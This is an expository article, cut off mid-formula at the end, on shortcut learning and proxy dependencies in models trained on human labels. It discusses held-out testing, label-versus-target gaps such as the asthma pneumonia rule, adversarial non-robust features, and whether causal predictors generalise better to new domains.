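# Shortcut learning and proxy dependencies in models trained on human labels

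## Labels, held-out tests and shortcuts

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a rule, called a model, to examples with answers supplied by people or institutions. The examples might be chest X-rays that doctors have marked for pneumonia, online comments that paid workers have rated for toxicity, or court files with a record of later arrests. The model then produces answers for new cases.

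A model trained on human labels picks up anything in the examples that helps to predict the labels, even if a person would not have looked at it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the data at hand but fails on the cases the task was meant to cover.

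### Training and the held-out test

Each example has an input x, such as the pixels of a scan, and a label y, the recorded answer, such as "pneumonia". The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, and f(x) is its prediction. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the prediction is from the label; the simplest one gives 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. Training changes the adjustable numbers, usually in many small steps, to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Training includes no separate definition of pneumonia, so what the model learns depends only on the inputs, the labels, the loss and any biases built into its design.

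A low training loss proves little, because a lookup table that stores every training example has a loss of zero. So developers set some labelled examples aside before training and score the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this buys. The score on n held-out examples is the empirical error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss on fresh examples from the same distribution (roughly, the same mix of cases with the same labels attached). The estimate is valid under three conditions. The held-out examples must be independent of the model, so they can have played no part in building it. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which statisticians abbreviate to "i.i.d.". And there must be enough of them.

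If all that holds, the score supports the conclusion that the model will do about this well on this problem with these labels, but not much more. The standard example is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Years later, researchers built a new test set for it, copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that established models did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the field had slowly tuned its models to the old test set. The researchers instead attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were put together.

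### Target, label and prediction

The Y in those formulas is the label, which is often not what people want to know. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the target, the fact or quality that people care about, and Y for what the data contain. Their examples of a target and its label include medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, and job performance and a supervisor's reviews. Training moves the model's prediction, Ŷ, towards Y, and the held-out test compares Ŷ with Y, so neither uses Y*.

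Even in ImageNet, where the labels look about as factual as labels get, a model can give reasonable answers that don't match the label. Each photograph has one label, but an estimated 20% of photographs have several plausible ones. A model gets five guesses per photograph and is marked correct if one of them matches the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a dog in a street with the label "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, although all five of its guesses are reasonable.

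Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that careful record-keeping would not close the gap. The main example is a 1995 project to build models that would help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on the team. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network predicted this well, with an area under the curve of 0.86, meaning that it ranked a patient who died above a patient who survived about 86% of the time. A second program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

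Asthmatics with pneumonia probably died less often because doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The deaths appear to have been counted correctly, but the doctors wanted to know how likely a patient was to die if everyone got the same care, and no hospital keeps records of that. A model could match every label and still lead doctors to send asthmatics home. Tal calls the habit of overlooking this the "label-matching conception of accuracy".

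A model can often average out random differences between the labels and the target. When the differences are systematic, however, it can predict the labels well and still be inaccurate on the target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) makes this point using re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

### Stars and moons

A model can learn the wrong rule even when the labels are perfect. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are also smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer neural network trained on these pictures easily classifies new ones of the same sort. When the experimenters break the link between position and category, its accuracy drops to chance, because it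 had learned to classify by position and ignored what the objects looked like.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules into four nested sets. The first contains every possible rule, most of which are useless. The second contains the rules that get the training examples right, and the third contains those that also get the held-out examples right. The fourth contains the rules that also work as intended when the test data differ systematically from the training data. This last test is usually called an "out-of-distribution" test, or a "shifted test" for short. A shortcut is a rule that is in the third set but not the fourth.

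Here is where five rules for the stars and moons end up:

| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Shifted test: positions changed | Shifted test: sizes changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a list of training pictures | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
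| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

(The network experiment covers the position rule. The other entries follow from what each rule computes.)

The last three rules are identical in the first two columns, so no amount of held-out testing can separate them. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. The network learned one rather than the other because of its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

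The two right-hand columns also differ from each other, because a shifted test exposes only the shortcuts that depend on whatever it shifts. Someone who tested only with changed positions would not have detected the pixel counter's shortcut.

### Three things that are easy to confuse with a shortcut

Overfitting is the easiest to tell apart. An overfitted rule depends on accidents of the particular training examples, like the lookup list in the table, and the held-out test is designed to detect it. More training data of the same sort usually helps, because chance patterns tend to disappear in a larger sample. More data helps much less with shortcuts. If cows stand on grass in most photographs, collecting ten times as many photographs of the same sort will not remove the correlation between cows and grass.

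Data leakage means that the model had information in training that it will not have in use. For example, a model that predicts whether a flight will be late might have "minutes late" among its inputs. Leakage can also occur between examples. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. In both cases the held-out score is an inaccurate estimate of how the model will do in use, even on cases just like those in the original data. With a shortcut, the score can be accurate for such cases. The metal token will also appear on the next scan from the same hospital, so the classifier will do as well on that scan as its developers expected.

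In practice, it can be hard to tell a shortcut from leakage. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark, all of which clinicians agreed require the accompanying image. The model scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, where guessing would give 20%. It may have learned which diagnoses tend to be the right option in questions like these, which would be a shortcut, or it may have seen some of the questions and their answers in its training text, which would be leakage. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, the score without images fell to 20%. This suggests a shortcut, but leakage could also explain the drop, because the model may need the original options to recognise a question it has memorised.

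The third confusion is between shortcuts and spurious correlations, and it is partly a matter of terminology. Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious if neither causes the other, so that it comes from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with how bright the night is because the phase of the moon drives both. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night might still do reasonably well. Its reliance on brightness is not a shortcut unless the task includes nights lit by street lamps, when brightness no longer depends mainly on the moon.

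A causal relationship can also produce a shortcut. Asthma lowered the death rate in Caruana's data because it led to intensive care, but the rule that asthma lowers risk was still dangerous for deciding whom to admit. So whether a dependency (a model's use of one variable to predict another) is causal doesn't determine whether it is a shortcut.

### Somebody has to say what was intended

Machine learning researchers mostly do not use the statistician's definition of a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded why each one objected to them. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike what a human would use (18%). A paper could give more than one reason. Only 4% appealed to causation.

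Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, found separate lines of research on much the same problem under the names "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans". The last is named after a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add "dataset bias", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias".

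In Steinmann and colleagues' definition, someone first marks which input features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the answer and another feature is then spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. They reserve "confounder" for its causal meaning, a common cause of two variables. Their running example is a set of photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the water birds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their own features. But if the task is to classify the birds in the same photographs by habitat, the background becomes the relevant feature and the birds' own features become spurious.

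Other papers have proposed definitions that need less human input, with mixed results. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls part of the input spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond the core part during training, but adds none once the model is in use. This definition is precise, but it doesn't cover the stars and moons example. Shape settles the answer in every training picture, so position adds nothing and does not count as spurious, even though the network used position. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by comparing how far two features mislead a model on examples where they conflict. They prove that, if a fully correct feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has a shortcut relative to that feature. This definition seems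 too broad to separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes.

The scheme of boxes has the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". "Passes shifted tests" must also refer to particular shifts, because, as Bell and Wang point out, no rule works under every conceivable one. Someone has to decide, for example, that a model should handle cows on beaches but need not handle white noise. The standard can't simply be what a person would do, because in medicine people often hope the model will do better than doctors.

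Three questions remain about models trained on human labels. When does a better held-out score justify keeping a dependency that looks absurd to people? If the inputs leave out something that matters to the label, how does the model come to rely on another variable in its place? And when does a model, like Clever Hans reading faces, learn to predict the labelers, with their habits, procedures and mistakes, instead of the facts they were supposed to record?

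## When a better held-out score justifies an unintuitive dependency

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same hospital records. One of them can use a variable that doctors consider irrelevant, and it scores better on held-out patients than the other. The argument for keeping the variable has four premises:

1. The variable improves prediction on fresh examples, and not only on the training examples.
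2. The people who use the model will apply it to data of the same kind.
3. The label is what they care about.
4. Acting on the predictions will not change the relation that the model relies on.

If all four are true, the doctors' objection seems to have little basis left. On the cases where the model will be used, including the variable makes its errors smaller on average when predicting the outcome that matters, and there may be a reason for the pattern that nobody has thought of yet. The variable could still make predictions worse for some group of patients, but so could ordinary-looking variables, and the developer can check for this in the data.

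An ordinary held-out test only checks the premise about fresh examples. (If two rules score equally, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, the argument favours neither.)

### What goes wrong when a premise is false

A gain on the held-out set can be luck, especially if the set is small. It can also come from selection. A developer who tries fifty unintuitive variables and keeps the one that raises the score most has used the held-out set to build the model.

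In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reanalyzed the 1990s pneumonia records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables. A doctor can see from each curve how that variable changes the predicted risk. The curve for age is flat up to 50 and then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. The researchers trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the records to see how much the curves varied. They think the drop above 100 is probably overfitting, because very few patients were over 95. The jump at 67 may be real. Nothing obvious happens to the lungs at that age, but many patients had recently retired, which could have changed their insurance, their activity and how quickly they went to a doctor. The researchers are less sure about the jump at 86, where doctors may start treating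 patients differently, and suggest training on another sample to see if it persists.

The premise that new data will be of the same kind as the held-out data fails when the X-ray classifier that relied on metal tokens is used at a new hospital. The pneumonia records contain a less obvious example. They include the level of urea nitrogen in each patient's blood, and a value of 0 usually means that nobody measured it or that doctors assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for patients with a 0, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. This dependency is sensible as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If a hospital started testing everyone on arrival, the model would lose this information, even though nothing about pneumonia had changed.

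When the label is re-arrest, a better held-out score doesn't by itself justify an unintuitive dependency, because a variable that predicts where police patrol can raise the score without helping to predict who reoffends.

The premise that acting on the predictions doesn't change the outcome is easy to overlook because it is trivially true of some forecasts, such as forecasts of rain. But if a hospital uses predictions of which patients will die to decide whom to treat, the predictions can affect who dies.

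### The asthma rule

A model that learns that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death can predict well on fresh examples. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a dataset of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, with 46 variables from each patient's medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each variable one weight, had an area under the curve of 0.843, and their own model had the highest at 0.857. Their model learned the asthma rule, as a logistic regression had done in the original project. The original team assumed that their neural net had learned it too.

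The model could fail even at the same hospital with the same sorts of patients, because the hospital would be using the model's predictions to choose their care.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 30% die if they go home, while 11% of other patients die. Doctors have been sending all the asthmatics to intensive care, so a model trained on the records correctly gives them a risk of 5%. If the hospital then decides to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthmatics will go home and 30% of them will die.

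Retraining might not solve the problem. If the hospital trains a new model on only the latest records, the model predicts a 30% risk of death for asthmatics, the hospital admits them again, and their death rate falls back to 5%. The next model will then rate their risk low enough to send them home. Each of these models could pass its held-out test, because the held-out patients come from the same period as the training patients and got the same care.

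Whether the same dependency is justified depends on what people do with the prediction. If the hospital wants to forecast next winter's pneumonia deaths under its current practices, it should include asthma, because the low risk for asthmatics will make the forecast better.

Another reason for the pattern, according to Caruana's lecture slides *Transparent ML* (2017), is that people with a history of asthma often go to a doctor sooner. If the hospital changed its admission policy, asthmatics would presumably still seek help early, but they would no longer all get intensive care. Part of the apparent benefit of asthma might therefore remain, and the asthma weight in the model doesn't separate that part from the part that would disappear.

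Once someone notices the rule, they can easily repair it in a model that people can read. Caruana and colleagues could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. A neural net is harder to edit, but they list several options, including retraining without the asthmatics and removing the asthma variable. They could also mark every asthmatic as having died, which would have reflected their care but also conflated care with death.

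The team in the 1990s rejected the neural net mainly because they did not know what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, so the net might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team used logistic regression instead, even though it scored lower. Their caution looks reasonable in hindsight, since the 2015 model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the original project, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that aggressive treatment explains them too.

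Repairing the rule will probably make the held-out score slightly worse. The held-out asthmatics got the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the unrepaired model predicts their deaths better. A developer who compared only scores would undo the repair.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Doctors understand the variable in the asthma rule, but image classifiers can depend on patterns that people cannot see, and those patterns provide a different test of the argument.

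An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog can still look exactly like a dog while a classifier labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that at least some of these failures come from real patterns in the photographs, which the model is right to use if its only task is to predict the labels. Many researchers had previously treated such failures as flukes of high-dimensional data or of a limited training set.

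They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

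Useful but non-robust features help on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse their relation to the label with a change too small for people to notice. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels looked wrong to a person. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they picked a new category, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the photograph a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these altered photographs and tested it on the unaltered test photographs with their original labels.

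If the tiny changes had been meaningless noise, the network would have learned nothing of use for the real test. Instead it did well. The researchers ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training set | Accuracy on original CIFAR-10 test | Accuracy on original reduced ImageNet test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
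| Changed photographs, new category picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, new category set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing, even though its numbers are the lowest. With random categories, the small changes might have added a trace of visible cat to the pictures labelled "cat", and a follow-up cited by Ilyas and colleagues found that a network could get a little accuracy from such traces. With a fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, and would do worse than guessing on the original test. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have relied on the invisible patterns even though the visible shapes consistently predicted the wrong category.

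The patterns also don't seem to be specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network, as we would expect if they were all learning the same features of the data.

Not every adversarial example uses predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some that do not, and that networks could not learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular trained model. So a model's sensitivity to an invisible change does not by itself show that the model is using a good predictor. The relabelling experiment does show this for the patterns it tested, because they helped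 classify untouched photographs.

The invisible patterns satisfy all four premises about as well as "has pointed ears" does when the task is sorting holiday photographs. But they fail the premise about data of the same kind when the model is a filter that people are trying to get past, because those people can choose inputs in which the pattern and the label disagree. The experiment doesn't show what happens in cases between these two, such as when everyone starts using a new type of camera.

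Developers can train a model to ignore such patterns by showing it adversarially changed images during training, but this can lower its accuracy on ordinary images because the model gives up real information. Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the patterns from the photographs and then training normally, which gave a fairly robust classifier. The later work found this method much less effective than adversarial training. At one limit on the size of the changes, its accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

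### Do causes work better in new places?

In both cases a relation in the training data stopped holding when something changed. An appealing remedy is to let the model use only the causes of the outcome. If smoking causes lung cancer in one city, it probably does in another, whereas the metal tokens will be different.

A theorem supports this idea. Suppose that the inputs include all the direct causes of Y, and that new domains (the machine learning term for places, periods or populations) differ only in the values of the inputs, however drastically, and not in how the causes produce Y. Then a predictor based on the relation between Y and its causes has the smallest possible worst-case error.

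*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested how well this works on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to identify "causal" variables, which almost certainly influence the outcome and are hard to explain as its effects. A broader "arguably causal" group also included variables that might be both causes and effects. For example, to predict diabetes across racial groups, they counted education and former smoking as causal, and obesity and diet as arguably causal. They classed high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes causes it.

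In all 16 tasks, models using all the available variables were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original domain and the new one. Their accuracy usually fell no more between domains than that of models using only causal variables, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. The causal models lost less accuracy in one task, predicting deaths in hospital, but only because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Adding anti-causal variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where the researchers could try it. Special-purpose causal learning methods did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal variables.

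Part of this result reflects how little information the causal models had, not the fact that their variables were causal. In two of the hospital tasks, the strict causal set had 5 variables out of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal variables did little more than predict the majority answer. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models using them lost about as much accuracy in a new domain as models using every variable, so restricting a model to plausible causes did not make it noticeably more stable.

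In the one odd task, models predicted whether students would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain rose when Nastl and Hardt removed the variable for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, and they could not explain the result.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that in the three datasets with the largest gaps, many of the supposedly causal variables had some of the largest changes between domains in their relation to the outcome. These included place of birth and race in the income data, and age in the data on public health insurance. For many of the non-causal variables, the relation barely changed. If a supposed cause's relation to its effect changes between domains, either it is not really a cause or some unmeasured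 variable is interfering.

This seems right, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nastl and Hardt themselves say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. The two sides still disagree about what a developer should do. Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the causal variables were stable before using them. But checking this requires data from several domains, and a developer who has those data could select the stable variables directly, whether or not they are causes.

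*When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, offers an explanation for why extra variables help. If a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution changes from place to place, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome will change too. Other variables that contain information about the hidden one can partly make up for this, even if they have no effect on the outcome. In one comparison using XGBoost, a standard method, accuracy in the new domain was 69.92% with causal variables, 76.72% with arguably causal ones and 77.00% with all variables. The gap was smaller in the original domain, where the corresponding accuracies were 81.24%, 84.84% and 85.22%. The accompanying paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), confirms in simulated data that such variables make the relation between inputs and outcome more stable, but argues that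 no finite set of them can fully remove the ambiguity.

A non-causal relation can also be stable because the causal relations behind it are stable. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a biological marker that shares a cause with a disease. If that cause produces both the marker and the disease through biological mechanisms, the marker may predict the disease equally well in different populations.

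Causal models do predict better in some studies, mostly simulations in which the researchers know exactly what changes. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated people with different smoking habits, diets and lung volumes, and trained models to predict lung cancer. On new people from the same population, models with all three variables did best. The researchers then simulated a randomised trial in which the way they selected participants removed the correlation between lung volume and the treatment. Models with only smoking and diet now did better. Lung volume in the simulation is a "collider", a common effect of other variables. Including a collider distorts the apparent effect of its causes, so the full models had learned the wrong effect of smoking. This error had not hurt their predictions while all the correlations stayed the same.

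The simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is harsher. One input is a noisy measurement of something that affects the outcome, but the sign of the measurement is reversed in the test data. The ordinary model's squared error was about 18 times as high on the test data as on the training data. More training data did not lower this ratio, because all of it came from before the reversal.

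There is less evidence from real data. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an estimated causal structure to build new variables from existing ones. On US census data, the system kept 91.4–95.2% of its original performance when models were moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A competing system that built variables from correlations did worse than the raw variables in two of the three moves. That is a good reason to be careful about inventing complicated predictors, but the experiment did not compare causes with non-causes, and the raw variables in the baseline were not all causes.

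The evidence so far supports preferring variables whose relation to the label is likely to stay the same, and causation is only one guide to which variables those are. It is a better guide when the expected change is large or when someone will intervene on the inputs. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful.

### How much an uninformative feature costs

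It is possible to calculate what a model loses by relying on a feature that has stopped being informative. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, whose definition of a spurious feature came up earlier, includes a short proof. Split the input z into a core part and a spurious part, and let h(z) be the model's prediction. Let h̄ be the average prediction for cases with the same core part:

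h̄(z_core) = E[h(z) | z_core].

This is the same model with its reliance on the spurious part averaged out. In use, the expected squared error is then

E[(h(z) − y)²] = E[(h̄(z_core) − y)²] + E[(h(z) − h̄(z_core))²].

The last term measures how much the spurious part changes the predictions. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the spurious part makes (almost) no difference to them.

Writing h − y as (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y), then squaring and averaging, gives the two terms above plus a cross term, 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)]. Among cases with the same core part, h varies only because of the spurious part, which the proof assumes is unrelated to y. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages. The average of h − h̄ is zero by definition, so the cross term is zero.

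For example, suppose the metal token on an X-ray is unrelated to pneumonia at a group of new hospitals. If, among scans with the same medical findings, the token raises the predicted probability by 0.1 on half and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error.

The condition is strict because it requires that, in deployment data, the spurious part add no information about the label once the core part is known. A feature that has only become less informative does not meet it. The proof also compares the model with an averaged version of itself, not with a new model trained without the feature, which might use the core part differently.

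The simulation by Machlanski and colleagues is simple enough to show what happens when the condition fails. They generate the outcome as

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training. They then test with s = 1, where the model with all the inputs wins, and with s = −1, where the model with only x wins. (As written, r helps to produce y, so it looks more like a cause with an unstable effect. The example is really about stability.)

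For other values of s, assume that there is plenty of training data and that r has mean zero and is unrelated to x. Let B be the variance of b · r. The model with all the inputs learns ax + b · r, so its error in use, beyond the unavoidable noise, is (1 − s)²B. For the model with only x, this error is s²B.

| s in use | Extra error with all inputs | Extra error with x only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (nothing has changed) | 0 | B |
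| 1/2 | B/4 | B/4 |
| 0 (r is uninformative) | B | 0 |
| −1 (the relation has reversed) | 4B | B |

The proof covers the row for s = 0, where the added error is exactly B. But in this example, the model with all the inputs is better whenever s is above 1/2, meaning the unstable inputs keep more than half their effect. This may partly explain why models with all the variables did so well in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks. In their own simulations, they also found that causal variables do better only when the shift is strong.

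An experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* comes closer to the condition than most real data can. The model predicts which of two optimisation programs will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both programs only compare values to see which is lower, so stretching the function's scale without changing the order of its values does not affect them. It does change 23 of the 59 features that describe the function to the model. The correct answers stayed the same on all 240 test problems after stretching, so any drop in the score had to come from the model's use of information that was irrelevant to the programs.

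The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. With all 59 features it fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model with only the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 both before and after. On the original problems, a developer would have had every reason to choose the model with 59 features. (The result is for 24 families of functions, and the experiment can't settle whether the smaller model would also come out ahead on others.)

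The 23 features still had some use, however. When the researchers calculated all the features from the order of the values rather than the values themselves, R² was 0.66 on both sets of problems. Adding stretched problems to the training set also helped considerably. So dropping a feature because some of its information won't stay predictive can also discard information that will.

The condition concerns data from the setting where people will use the model, so the most direct way to check it is to collect some labelled examples there. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out how many examples this takes for linear models. In the paper's example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and the new patients have different skin tones. The difference in skin tone changes the first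 symptom, but the developer doesn't know whether it changes the second. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom may make it better.

With n labelled examples from the new population, the developer can reliably benefit from choosing between such models if their errors differ by more than roughly 1/n. No method can do so reliably when the difference is smaller. A difference of 0.01 in squared error therefore takes around 100 examples to exploit, ignoring constants. This result requires plenty of data from the old population, limits on how different the inputs are, and a carefully designed selection method. Picking the model with the best score on the new examples might take around 10,000 examples. Large changes tend to produce large differences between the models, which make the choice more important and a small sample more useful.

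Such a sample would not have exposed the asthma rule if doctors at the new hospital also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. The asthmatics there would also have died less often, so the new examples would have supported the rule. Finding out what happens to asthmatics without that care would require withholding it, which Caruana and colleagues point out is usually unethical.

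## Weighing how plausible a rule looks against how well it predicts

Suppose a developer trains a model to identify dog breeds, and in the training photographs every husky stands on snow and no other dog does. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits all of these photographs. So does the rule "it's a husky if most pixels in the bottom half are white". The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so the two rules get the same score on them too. The rules give different answers only for photographs like a husky on grass or a poodle on snow.

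Most people would pick the wolf-like dog, even if they had never heard of huskies, because they know that breed names describe dogs and not the ground. They are relying on a human prior, a judgement of how plausible a rule is before seeing how well it predicts. An untrained network has no information about breed names, but it will still learn one rule, the other, or some mixture during training.

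### What breaks the tie in ordinary training

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

They generated artificial data in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of each number z usually matches the label, and the predictivity is

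ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)).

To make the model's input, the researchers multiplied each of the two numbers by an amplification factor, spread each result across 100 numbers and added the two sets together. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more amplified, networks favoured the shortcut. When the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature, networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. That classifier makes some use of the shortcut because the two features are correlated. The researchers measured this excess reliance on a scale from −1 to 1, and one trained network scored 0.53. Deeper networks had more of this bias. Linear models had little, but a single hidden layer of ordinary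 nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also have a proof for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its average from zero in each class. A network with ReLU units (a very common nonlinear kind) is then more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal at any amplification. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The proof relies on several approximations, and real networks may well switch at a different ratio.

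Snow that fills half a photograph is probably very available. To test the effect of size, the researchers drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it was the larger shape, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. They found something similar in the photographs of land birds and water birds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying these birds.

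Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which features networks use when several predict the label perfectly. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, then tested them on pictures that combined the four in every possible way. With three categories, a network that relies only on colour will score 100% on the test pictures when colour is treated as the right answer, and 33.3% when shape is.

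All three network designs tested relied mainly on colour, with accuracies near 100%. One, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size took its place.

They explain this order by how complex each cue is. As a rough measure, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training pictures by a given cue with less than 1% error. It needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers) for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. Earlier theoretical work suggests why this would matter. If someone picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most roughly

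2^(−aK(f) + b),

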